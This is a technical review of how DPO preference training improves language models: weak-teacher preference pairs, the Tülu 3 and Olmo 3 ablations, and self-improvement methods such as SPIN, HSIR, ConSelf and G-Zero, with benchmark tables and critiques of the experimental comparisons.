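According to the delta learning hypothesis, preference training on some pairs takes a model beyond the quality of the chosen answer $y_w$, even though $y_w$ is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it does not help or does harm. In these pairs, $y_w$ is still better than the rejected answer $y_l$, so $\mu(x,y_w)>\mu(x,y_l)$, where $\mu(x,y)$ is the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

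Geng and colleagues first tested this on a countable feature, the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 sections | 6.1 |

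SFT trained the model towards writing three sections. DPO taught it that more sections are better than fewer, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. The experiment confirms the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can exaggerate a stylistic difference as readily as it might extend a useful one.

In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers, so they contained only what the model could already produce. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. DPO raised the 8B model's average on eight benchmarks only slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. Reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2, so the gain depended on which answer was preferred.

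### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a direction $\theta$ in $d$ dimensions that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of $\langle\theta,x\rangle$. The correct labels come from an unknown direction $\theta^*$. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a model's error rate is its angle from $\theta^*$ divided by 180°. A student with 80% accuracy is therefore 36° from $\theta^*$, and two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° from it.

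Training makes the student prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's. The loss is simpler than DPO's, with no reference model and no weight that fades as the margin grows. On average, each step moves the student along $v=\theta_c-\theta_r$, the better teacher's direction minus the worse one's, with both scaled to length 1. Write α for the cosine of a model's angle from the truth, with subscripts 0, $c$ and $r$ for the student and the two teachers. Training initially improves the student if

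$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_v\rangle\;>\;0$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are perpendicular to the truth. The first term is the useful signal, which is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other. The second does harm if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own.

In the example, the useful signal is (0.588 − 0.309) × (1 − 0.809²), or about 0.096. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so with 2,000 dimensions the second term is typically only about 0.013. Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student above 2,000 dimensions.

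The improvement is tiny, though. If the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. With unlimited training, the student would end up along $v$, which is only 57% accurate, so training has to stop early. The theorem also doesn't explain why SFT does harm. In the same idealised case, a student trained only on the better teacher's labels would rise to about 82% and then fall towards the teacher's 70%. Real language models learn from similar text, so their errors are probably less independent than those of random directions.

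### Matching the Tülu 3 preference data

The largest test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed SFT but not preference training. Its developers had built their preference data from the answers of strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had spent about $10,000 on having GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one, and did not use a judge to score them.

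The table includes both MATH, a set of competition math problems, and PopQA, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU | PopQA | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B (wrote chosen answers) | 63.1 | 77.7 | 69.5 | 15.7 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (wrote chosen answers) | 39.6 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 19.4 | 55.5 |
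| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 31.2 | 76.0 | 66.1 | 29.6 | 57.2 |
| After DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 69.4 | 31.7 | 63.4 |
| After DPO, Llama 3B over 1B | 40.9 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 30.3 | 61.1 |
| After DPO, original Tülu 3 data | 42.6 | 84.2 | 69.8 | 30.3 | 63.0 |

The Qwen pairs beat the original data by 0.4 points on average. About 0.3 of that comes from AlpacaEval 2, which is judged by an AI, so the two datasets are best treated as equally good. AlpacaEval 2 also accounts for about a third of the gain over the SFT model. The rest includes large gains in maths, which are hard to explain by style alone.

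Qwen 2.5 3B scored twice as high as Tülu on MATH, so some of Tülu's improvement from the Qwen pairs could have come from learning from a model that was better at math. The Llama pairs provide a cleaner test on GSM8K, because neither Llama model was better at it than Tülu. DPO on those pairs still raised Tülu's GSM8K score by 5.5 points.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Gains grew with the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers were as good as the student's, their quality mattered little. The student got worse in two pairings, where the 72B model's answers were preferred to those of the 32B or 14B model. Both the chosen and rejected answers lost probability in these runs, a harmful case of likelihood displacement. Since both were much better than the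 student's own answers, training was probably suppressing good behaviour.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, repeated the approach on Qwen3-8B using only questions from GSM8K. DPO raised the average score on four benchmarks from 72.5 to 73.3, 74.7 or 77.2, depending on which model family supplied the pairs. The labels were noisy. Only about a fifth of the pairs had one correct and one incorrect final answer, and in a third of those the smaller model's answer was the correct one. However, in a separate experiment on answering questions with a search tool, pairs from the ZeroSearch models lowered the student's score by 1.3 points.

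### The Olmo 3 ablations

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models whose developers used the same idea to improve reasoning. They had Qwen3-32B write the chosen answers and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B write the rejected ones, both with full reasoning traces. They then compared DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen answers alone, the control missing from the reports on specialised models.

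The tests included AIME (a difficult American school mathematics competition), LiveCodeBench (programming problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

| Test | 7B model after SFT | Further SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
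| GPQA | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| MMLU | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of 10 tests | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered every score, while DPO raised all the maths and coding scores. The gain therefore depended on the rejected answers, at least with these training settings. Unlike those in the Llama pairs in the Tülu test, the chosen answers came from a model that was far stronger than the student and averaged 83.2. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that SFT failed because these answers were weaker than the ones the student had already learned from.

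They also ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards from both the SFT and the DPO versions of the 7B model.

| Training | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | Average of 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6 | 67.8 | 74.9 | 70.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 62.7 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 72.7 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 70.7 | 77.4 | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 64.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 74.1 |

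DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave the best average. Ettinger and colleagues write that reinforcement learning yields greater improvements after DPO, but in this table it added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 after SFT alone. DPO therefore raised the starting score but not the gain from reinforcement learning. DPO alone also beat reinforcement learning alone, which makes it a serious baseline for reasoning. However, the comparison rests on single runs, and 1,000 steps may be too few to show the full benefit of reinforcement learning. When the team extended the 32B model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1.

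The way the team built the pairs had a large effect on the result. For the Instruct models, which answer without a reasoning trace, they first updated an older data recipe by using better models to write the answers. This didn't improve the results, probably because both answers in each pair were now good. Choosing worse rejected answers raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4, and adding pairs from a large and a small model raised it to 60.4. Scores on logic puzzles and chat stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. A researcher who builds a DPO baseline from pairs of similarly good answers, or trains it for too long, could easily underestimate the method.

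### What separates the better answer from the worse one

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the expectation that DPO improves reasoning by learning from the difference between right and wrong solutions. They trained Nemotron-8B on four sets of pairs built from the same 3,500 maths problems, using solutions written by Nemotron-4B. The sets covered every combination of correct and incorrect for the chosen and rejected answers, including pairs that preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one.

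All four sets of preference pairs raised the average maths score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones worked best, and pairs of two incorrect answers worked worst. Correctness therefore mattered, but the best and worst sets differed by only 1.1 points. Even preferring incorrect answers to correct ones raised the score, which suggests that DPO did not mainly learn which answer was right.

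Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. A well-organised solution that fails because of one slip can be better reasoned than a muddled one that is correct. A model that learns to reason more carefully from such pairs can solve new problems, even if the pairs sometimes favour the wrong answer. Its capability would then improve without it learning much about which answers are correct.

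But the results with reversed pairs warrant some caution. At the first step of DPO, swapping the chosen and rejected answers exactly reverses the gradient. If a small step in one direction helps, a small step in the opposite direction should hurt, as it did in the reversed experiment by Geng and colleagues. If the correct-over-incorrect and incorrect-over-correct sets contained the same solutions, something other than the preference must have contributed to the gains in both. One possible cause is that Lee and colleagues used the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which can inflate small gains.

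Lee and colleagues next selected training pairs by the quality of their reasoning. A judge model scored each solution from 1 to 5 on its use of the facts in the problem, overall strategy, coherence from step to step, accuracy of calculation and freedom from irrelevant material. They then trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest difference on each measure. Selecting by coherence was the most consistently useful. With 1,000 pairs, the best selections raised accuracy by about 2 points on both easier and harder maths. With 5,000, results on the harder problems were within 0.65 points of those from the full set of 16,500.

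It is less clear that the model learns step coherence. The top 1,000 pairs selected by step coherence and the top 1,000 selected by strategy overlapped by 87.1%, so the effects of the two criteria are hard to separate in this experiment. Lee and colleagues also don't report results for random subsets of the same size, which would show how much of the efficiency comes from selection.

*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that DPO is poorly suited to reasoning because a solution is either right or wrong, and being better than another is not enough. Late in the paper's runs, the margin between chosen and rejected answers grew mainly because the rejected answers became less likely. But suppressing bad reasoning may be useful. On science and engineering questions outside the training data, Lee and colleagues found accuracies of 57.3% and 57.1% when the rejected answers were incorrect, compared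 with 56.7% and 56.6% when they were correct. The difference is small but consistent with the idea that avoiding bad reasoning helps.

### New skill or more reliable use of an old one

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it more often succeeds at problems it could already solve some of the time. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

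$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@32 of 97%. Training that made it succeed every time would greatly raise pass@1 and barely change pass@32. A rise in pass@32 therefore suggests that the model now solves problems it almost never solved before.

Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO improved pass@k on AIME 2024 and 2025 at values of $k$ up to 32, and they conclude that it expanded the student model's "reasoning frontier". The pass@k improvement is the most direct evidence that DPO added new skill. The student could have learned that skill from the chosen answers, because Qwen3-32B wrote them and scored 12 points higher than the student on AIME 2025.

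However, 32 attempts are too few to distinguish a missing skill from a rare one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@32 is about 3%. Raising its success rate to 10% would lift pass@32 to 97%, even though the model could already solve the problem. Sampling thousands of answers from the SFT model would be a stricter test. Each year's AIME also has only 30 problems, so a few problems can noticeably change the curve.

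*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen et al., 2026) tests models that translate problems into formal logic and check them with an automatic solver. In its 4-billion-parameter model, DPO after SFT mainly improved reliability. It raised pass^4, the probability that all four attempts are correct, from 89.2% to 91.7%, but pass@4 only from 99.5% to 99.8%. Of 7,254 problems, both versions solved 7,213 at least once, the DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version alone solved another 8. However, this experiment could hardly have detected a new skill, because the SFT model had almost no unsolved problems left and many of the questions were multiple-choice, where guessing among four options gives a pass@4 of 68%.

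The subjects in which models improved also suggest that DPO drew on existing abilities. Sun and colleagues trained only on grade-school maths, yet their best set of pairs raised MMLU from 78.5 to 81.8 and GPQA from 42.1 to 46.5. When Lee and colleagues used stronger models to write the chosen maths solutions, the student's maths scores hardly changed, but its science and coding results kept improving. In Olmo 3, adding more coding prompts to the preference data lowered coding scores. If DPO mainly taught the content of its training answers, gains should be largest in the subjects those answers cover. A general improvement in how the model works through problems fits these results better.

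Part of that improvement may come from the model writing out more of its working. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so pairs from a large and a small model also teach the student to write more. When Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length for the chat pairs of the Instruct models, answers became shorter and scores on AIME and MATH were lower. As in the earlier experiments on the superficial alignment hypothesis, changing how a model writes can change which problems it can solve.

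### Reasoning benchmarks and specialist facts

A maths problem supplies most of the information needed to solve it, and the methods it requires appear many times in pretraining data. A model can also check its steps and correct mistakes. But it can't work out the licensed dose of a drug or the holding of an obscure court case this way if it has never stored the fact. The Olmo 3 results at each stage allow a rough comparison between reasoning, as tested by AIME 2025, and recall, as tested by PopQA. MMLU requires some of both.

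| Model | AIME 2025, SFT → DPO | MMLU, SFT → DPO | PopQA, SFT → DPO → reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 57.6 → 62.7 | 74.9 → 74.8 | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 |
| Think 32B | 66.2 → 70.7 | 85.3 → 85.2 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 |
| Instruct 7B | 7.2 → 20.4 | 67.1 → 69.1 | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 |
| Instruct 32B | 8.2 → 23.3 | 79.0 → 81.9 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |

DPO raised AIME scores by 4.5 to 15 points. MMLU scores rose by 2 to 3 points in the Instruct models but did not change in the Think models, which write out a reasoning trace. PopQA scores rose by about 4 to 5 points in all four models, far more than they usually vary between runs, so DPO can improve factual recall as well as reasoning.

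But the PopQA gains seem to come more from the models using facts they already knew than from learning new ones. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers for Think 32B, scored 30.7 on PopQA, below Think 32B's 33.1 before DPO. Similarly, DPO raised Tülu's PopQA score from 29.6 to 31.7 with chosen answers from a model that scored 15.7. Neither Think 32B nor Tülu is likely to have learned many of these facts from a model that knew fewer of them. Reinforcement learning then reversed some or all of the gain in every Olmo model, as one would expect if DPO had changed how readily the models answered.

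These experiments therefore do not contradict DPO's failures on stored facts in Yamamoto and Kawahara's work. The Olmo pairs contrasted a strong model's reasoning with a very weak model's, whereas most of the rejected answers in the QuALITY experiment were already correct. On specialist tasks that combine recall with reasoning, such as diagnosis, DPO could also raise scores by improving only the reasoning.

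## DPO in self-improvement papers: comparisons, results and fairness

In self-improvement papers, the model being trained usually writes at least one of the two answers in each preference pair, and often both, whereas other models wrote the pairs in the Tülu and Olmo 3 experiments. DPO's role also varies from paper to paper, and what a reported win over DPO means depends on that role. DPO can be a baseline trained on the same data as the proposed method, a baseline with better supervision, the training step inside the proposed method, or a final stage that an ablation (an experiment that removes one component) leaves out.

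### SPIN and its stagnation

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, reuses the data from SFT. In each round, the model answers the SFT prompts again, and SPIN pairs the dataset's answer, as chosen, with the model's own answer, as rejected. It then applies the DPO loss, with the model from the start of the round as the reference. Chen and colleagues reported that SPIN outperformed a DPO model trained with extra preference data from GPT-4. The DPO model had better supervision but also different training data. Since both models used essentially the same loss, the experiment mainly compares two sources of preference pairs.

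SPIN's gains did not last in later tests reported in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025). The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on six benchmarks rose from 58.7% after SFT to 59.6% in the first round of SPIN, then fell to 59.0% in the second and 58.6% in the third.

The DPO gradient suggests a reason. At the start of a round, the model equals its reference, so every pair has a weight of one half. The average step is then

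$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is zero because it equals the gradient of the total probability of all answers, which is always one. If the model samples its rejected answers from its own unmodified distribution, the first step of each round is therefore an SFT step on the dataset's answers. The model has already had SFT on those answers, so little of this signal may be left. On average, the rejected answers start to matter only once the model differs from the version that generated them.

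Yang and colleagues instead attribute the stagnation to a large gap they observe in log-probability between the dataset's answers and the model's, which they argue makes the loss and its gradient small. But the DPO loss subtracts the same gap under the reference model, so the margin is zero at the start of every round, however large the gap is.

DNPO, the paper's own method, makes two changes. The first is to use GPT-4o-mini's scores to choose the preferred answer, because GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the model's answers at least as highly as the dataset's. The second is to add trainable noise to the reference model's scores for rejected answers, which keeps the margin small and the gradient strong. With DNPO, Zephyr's average rose to 61.2%. Llama-3.2-3B reached 52.8%, compared with 51.4% after SFT and at most 51.9% with SPIN.

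This comparison is uneven because DNPO had labels from a stronger model and SPIN did not. Adding those labels to SPIN, without DNPO's noise, in effect gives ordinary DPO on AI-labelled pairs. Yang and colleagues tested this version as an ablation, and it outperformed SPIN in each round, so some of DNPO's advantage comes from its labels rather than its new loss.

The labels may also favor made-up details. One prompt gave tasting notes for a red wine and asked for a description of its wooden box, which the notes barely described. The SPIN model replied that it did not have the details. The DNPO model invented a hinged lid, a felt lining and exact dimensions, and Yang and colleagues present this as an example of DNPO's better answers. A judge with the same preference would be a poor source of labels in medicine or law.

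### A multi-model method without a DPO baseline

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) addressed stagnation by training several copies of a model. Three generators answer each question, and three critics revise the answers in a debate. A majority vote then selects the answers for fine-tuning, and each copy trains on its own successful answers, which keeps the copies different. With Phi-3 as the starting model, accuracy on the easier levels of the MATH benchmark rose from 58.8% after one round to 66.0% after five. A single model trained on such data peaked after one round.

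Subramaniam and colleagues compared their method with voting, debate without training, and two methods based on SFT. They did not compare it with DPO, although they suggest combining the two in future work. A DPO baseline would have needed little extra data, because the debates already produce answers that disagree with the majority, and these could serve as the rejected answers.

A fair comparison would also have to account for the computation used to answer each question. On MMLU, debate alone raised Llama 3 from 60.4% to 65.8%, and fine-tuning the debaters raised it to 68.8%, so nearly two thirds of the improvement came from using more computation per question. A DPO model that answers each question once would not have that advantage.

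### The same loss with different pairs

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Better, Faster*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote for MedQA questions. For about 8,300 more questions, the models had only the correct answers and had to write their own solutions.

The paper that proposes HSIR uses iterative reasoning preference optimization (IRPO), a method from 2024, as its DPO baseline. In each of three rounds, the model writes ten solutions per question. IRPO pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones and trains the model on these pairs, using the DPO loss plus a likelihood term on the correct solution. HSIR uses the same loss but selects the solutions differently.

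First, HSIR recovers correct solutions from failed ones. A model may reach the correct answer, C, halfway through a solution, then switch to B. HSIR cuts the solution where the correct answer first appears and has the model conclude from there, trying up to five times. Second, HSIR uses the model's hidden embeddings to identify and discard correct solutions whose reasoning steps are too repetitive.

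| Training | MedQA, 1.5B | MedQA, 3B | MedQA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 solutions | 38.1 | 49.0 | 62.5 |
| IRPO, third round | 43.9 | 49.1 | 60.6 |
| GRPO | 46.3 | 57.0 | 66.5 |
| HSIR with DPO, third round | 50.9 | 60.6 | 70.5 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to all questions | 46.6 | 58.7 | 74.0 |

Which method looks better depends on the choice of preference pairs. GRPO beats IRPO by 2 to 8 points, but DPO on HSIR's pairs beats GRPO by about 4 points. In the two smaller models, DPO on these pairs even beats SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to every question. This is one of the clearest cases in which DPO greatly improves scores on a specialist exam.

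However, HSIR can recover solutions only to questions the model has answered correctly by itself, and it skips the rest. It therefore seems to make the model's existing knowledge more reliable, and the improvement does not require new medical facts.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the 7B models on subjects outside their training.

| Trained on → tested on | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
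|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → MedQA | IRPO | 52.6 | 48.4 | 41.3 |
| GSM8K → MedQA | HSIR with DPO | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.5 |
| MedQA → GPQA | IRPO | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| MedQA → GPQA | HSIR with DPO | 28.8 | 31.7 | 34.6 |

IRPO lost 11 points on MedQA over three rounds of training on grade-school maths. HSIR prevented this drop, and its GPQA score rose every round. Both methods used the same loss function, so the decline cannot be a general property of iterative DPO.

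All three IRPO scores on GPQA are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some answers may have been unfinished or in the wrong form. The drop on MedQA could have a similar cause, because GSM8K answers are numbers, while MedQA answers are chosen from several options. The published scores do not distinguish these failures from lost knowledge.

### What self-generated pairs leave out

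To build a pair from its own attempts, a model has to get a question right at least once and wrong at least once. If each of $K$ attempts is correct with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1-p^{K}-(1-p)^{K}$$

If the model attempts each question ten times, a question it answers correctly half the time will almost always yield a pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The chance falls to 40% at a success rate of 5%, and to 1% at a success rate of 0.1%. The training data therefore consists mostly of questions the model can already answer some of the time. Even the 7B model in Zhong and colleagues' preliminary tests left more than 500 questions without a correct solution. If the model doesn't know a fact, both answers will usually lack it, so training on a preference between them can't teach it.

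A second difficulty is that labels may be wrong when no one has the correct answers. A reversed label reverses the gradient at the first step, so a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong labels among otherwise similar pairs multiplies the useful signal by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% wrong labels, 40% of the signal remains. Majority voting can make this worse in a field with common misconceptions, because the model may repeat the same false answer in most of its attempts.

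The answers may also be too alike. When two answers share most of their wording and content, the difference between them may have little to do with quality. Similar answers also risk likelihood displacement, as the CHES score predicts.

### Selecting problems by agreement

Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, tackled the label problem in programming. Their models had problem descriptions and test inputs but not the correct outputs. For each problem, a model wrote 15 programs, and the researchers grouped those that produced the same outputs. If group $j$ contains a share $s_j$ of the programs that run, the disagreement is

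$$H=-\sum_j s_j\log s_j$$

$H$ is about 0.63 if the groups have 12, 2 and 1 programs, and about 2.71 if all 15 programs behave differently. The method, ConSelf, discards problems on which the programs disagree too much, since the model probably has no reliable solution, and those on which all programs agree, since they offer nothing to compare. It then uses the program that agrees most with the others as the preferred response, and gives each pair a weight equal to that program's level of agreement.

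The table gives average scores over several coding benchmarks.

| Training | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 61.6 | 71.6 |
| SFT on preferred programs, all problems | 32.2 | 57.9 | 70.0 |
| DPO, all problems | 33.7 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| Weighted DPO, all problems | 33.9 | 61.0 | 72.3 |
| DPO, selected problems | 34.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Weighted DPO, selected problems (ConSelf) | 35.7 | 63.3 | 74.4 |

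Training with DPO on all problems made two of the three models worse than no training. Ordinary DPO improved all three once the bad problems were removed, and weighting the pairs added about another point. A paper that reported only the first result would have made DPO look useless as a baseline.

The reason is that only about 15% of DeepSeek-Coder's unfiltered pairs had a correct program as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response, judged by the true outputs, which the model never saw in training. The strictest filter raised this share to over 60% but left fewer pairs, and the best results came from a less strict setting.

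ConSelf trained DeepSeek-Coder on 6,372 pairs, while DPO on all problems used 46,734, so fewer training steps could have explained some of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues checked this by selecting the same number of examples by the model's confidence in its tokens. With that selection, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder scored below their starting points, so the improvement depended on which problems ConSelf kept as well as how many.

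The method would be harder to apply to specialist facts. Incorrect programs often fail in different ways, but a model that has learned something false about a drug may give the same wrong dose every time.

### Learning from hints

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO in a system that needs neither correct answers nor a judge. A proposer model writes questions and hints, and a generator model answers each question with and without the hint. DPO then trains the generator to prefer the hinted answer, so that it may learn to write such answers without the hint.

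The reward for the proposer depends on how much a hint $h$ changes the generator's view of its unhinted answer $a$ to a question $q$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\Big]$$

The score is high if the hint makes the original answer much less likely. GRPO trains the proposer to achieve high scores, with penalties for long hints and repetitive questions. For DPO, however, Huang and colleagues keep only the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. They argue that a very effective hint may give away the answer, and that the resulting text would differ too much from what the generator writes by itself.

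| Measure | Qwen3-8B-Base, before → after two rounds | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before → after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.4 → 11.2 | 5.9 → 6.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 → 12.4 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.9 → 8.5 | 24.1 → 27.9 |
| Average of seven measures | 34.0 → 35.4 | 42.8 → 43.9 |

The gains are small on average, and the largest maths gain appears in only one of the two models. Four of the seven measures are different ways of scoring the same instruction-following test, so the average depends heavily on that test. The filter on δ makes little difference. In the first round with Qwen, the average was 35.0 with it and 34.7 without it.

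The first round of DPO used at most 730 pairs, fewer than one in ten of them about maths, yet Qwen's average on the two AIME tests rose by 3 points. Such a small dataset could hardly have taught Qwen much maths, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to structure its answers better instead of memorising content.

The scoring does not check whether a hint is true. A false hint can also make the original answer less likely, and the proposer starts from the same kind of model as the generator, so it has no separate source of facts. Huang and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a simplified version of the system, but the guarantee includes an error term for wrongly labelled pairs. The main experiments do not compare the method with SFT on the hinted answers, which would show whether the rejected answers contributed anything.

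### Expert answers or the model's own explanations

If a model cannot solve a problem, a developer can take the chosen answer for DPO from an expert, or get it by telling the model the correct result and asking it to explain. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these two sources on maths problems. The rejected answers were the model's own attempts without the result. In the offline version, all the answers came from the starting model. In the online version, the model wrote new ones during training. The table gives pass@4 scores.

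| Model and test | Offline: own explanation | Offline: expert solution | Online: own explanation | Online: expert solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 45.7 | 38.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 71.2 | 63.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 54.3 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 80.1 | 69.6 | 85.4 | 76.3 |

The model's own explanations worked better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 7 to 11 points. The exception, Llama on MATH in the online version, contradicts Zhou and colleagues' statement that self-explanations were consistently better.

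Expert solutions also produced a misleadingly low loss. Suppose an expert's solution contains ten words that the model would use with a probability of only 0.001 each. Training that raises each probability to 0.01 adds 2.3 per word to the log-probability, or 23 in total. If nothing else changes, this reduces the DPO loss at β = 0.1 from 0.69 to about 0.10. Yet the model would still choose each of those words only once in a hundred times, so it has learned to recognise the expert's text but not to write it.

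There is also a reason to expect useful reasoning when the model knows the result. Let $X(c)$ be the probability that reasoning $c$ leads to the correct result. If the model takes the result into account as Bayes' rule prescribes, it chooses each line of reasoning in proportion to its original probability times $X(c)$. The average chance of success then becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\mathbb{E}[X]}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[X]$$

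If a model is equally likely to use either of two lines of reasoning, which lead to the correct result 10% and 50% of the time, their average success rate is 30%. Showing the model the result makes it use the second line five times as often as the first, which raises the average to about 43%.

A real model may not follow Bayes' rule, and it can generate a plausible but unfounded justification for a result. This is a particular risk with specialist facts, which the model often can't derive. Zhou and colleagues consider SFT more efficient for teaching new knowledge. In their view, training of this kind is unlikely to help if a model can't produce better reasoning even when given the answer. Their result supports keeping unfamiliar expert text out of DPO pairs for reasoning, but it doesn't justify doing without experts when the model lacks the facts.

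### Adding facts first, then correcting mistakes

*ALAS* (Atreja, 2025) describes a system that keeps a model up to date, using SFT and DPO for separate tasks. An agent searches the web for recent information on a topic and writes questions and answers with sources. SFT trains the model on these. A judge model then tests it, and DPO trains it on the questions it got wrong, with the reference answer as the chosen response and the model's wrong answer as the rejected one.

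Accuracy on new Python features rose from about 15% to 90% after two rounds. On recently discovered security vulnerabilities, it rose from at most 10% to about 85%. Atreja describes DPO as a way to correct the model, not to teach it knowledge, and reports that it brought "modest but consistent gains" but gives no figure. When the agent could not search the web, it wrote superficial or wrong questions and answers about new features, and fine-tuning on them did not make the model more accurate. So the new facts came from retrieval and entered the model mainly through SFT.

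The reported scores are only rough evidence because the tests had between 10 and 50 questions and a language model graded most of them. The DPO pairs also come from mistakes the model made in the evaluation. If the final evaluation reused the same questions, the score after DPO would partly reflect training on the test. Using new questions would avoid this.

### On-policy self-distillation as a rival

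On-policy self-distillation is now the main alternative to DPO for teaching a model new knowledge from examples or documents. Shenfeld and colleagues derive it from the same closed-form solution as DPO. Both methods express the reward through the ratio between an ideal model and the current one. DPO then uses preference pairs to find the ideal model. Self-distillation assumes that the model already behaves like it when it has a demonstration $c$ in its prompt, which gives the reward

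$$r(x,y,c)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Apart from the division by length, this is the G-Zero score with the sign reversed and a demonstration in place of the hint. G-Zero uses the score to choose questions and hints, while self-distillation trains the model on the full set of token probabilities behind the score.

This difference matters for new facts. Suppose the student is about to name the region hit by an earthquake. It gives the correct name a probability of 0.0001, but the teacher, which has the source in its prompt, gives it 0.9. Forward KL divergence, one common form of the training loss, changes each token's logit in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is about 0.9 here. The student can therefore learn the name even though it would almost never have written it. DPO on the student's own attempts would have no answer containing the name to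 prefer.

Reverse KL divergence fits the theory better than forward KL, but it multiplies the push on each token by the student's probability for that token. If the student assigns a probability of 0.95 to a wrong name and the teacher assigns it 0.02, the push towards the correct name is only about 0.001. This may be one reason Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with forward KL.

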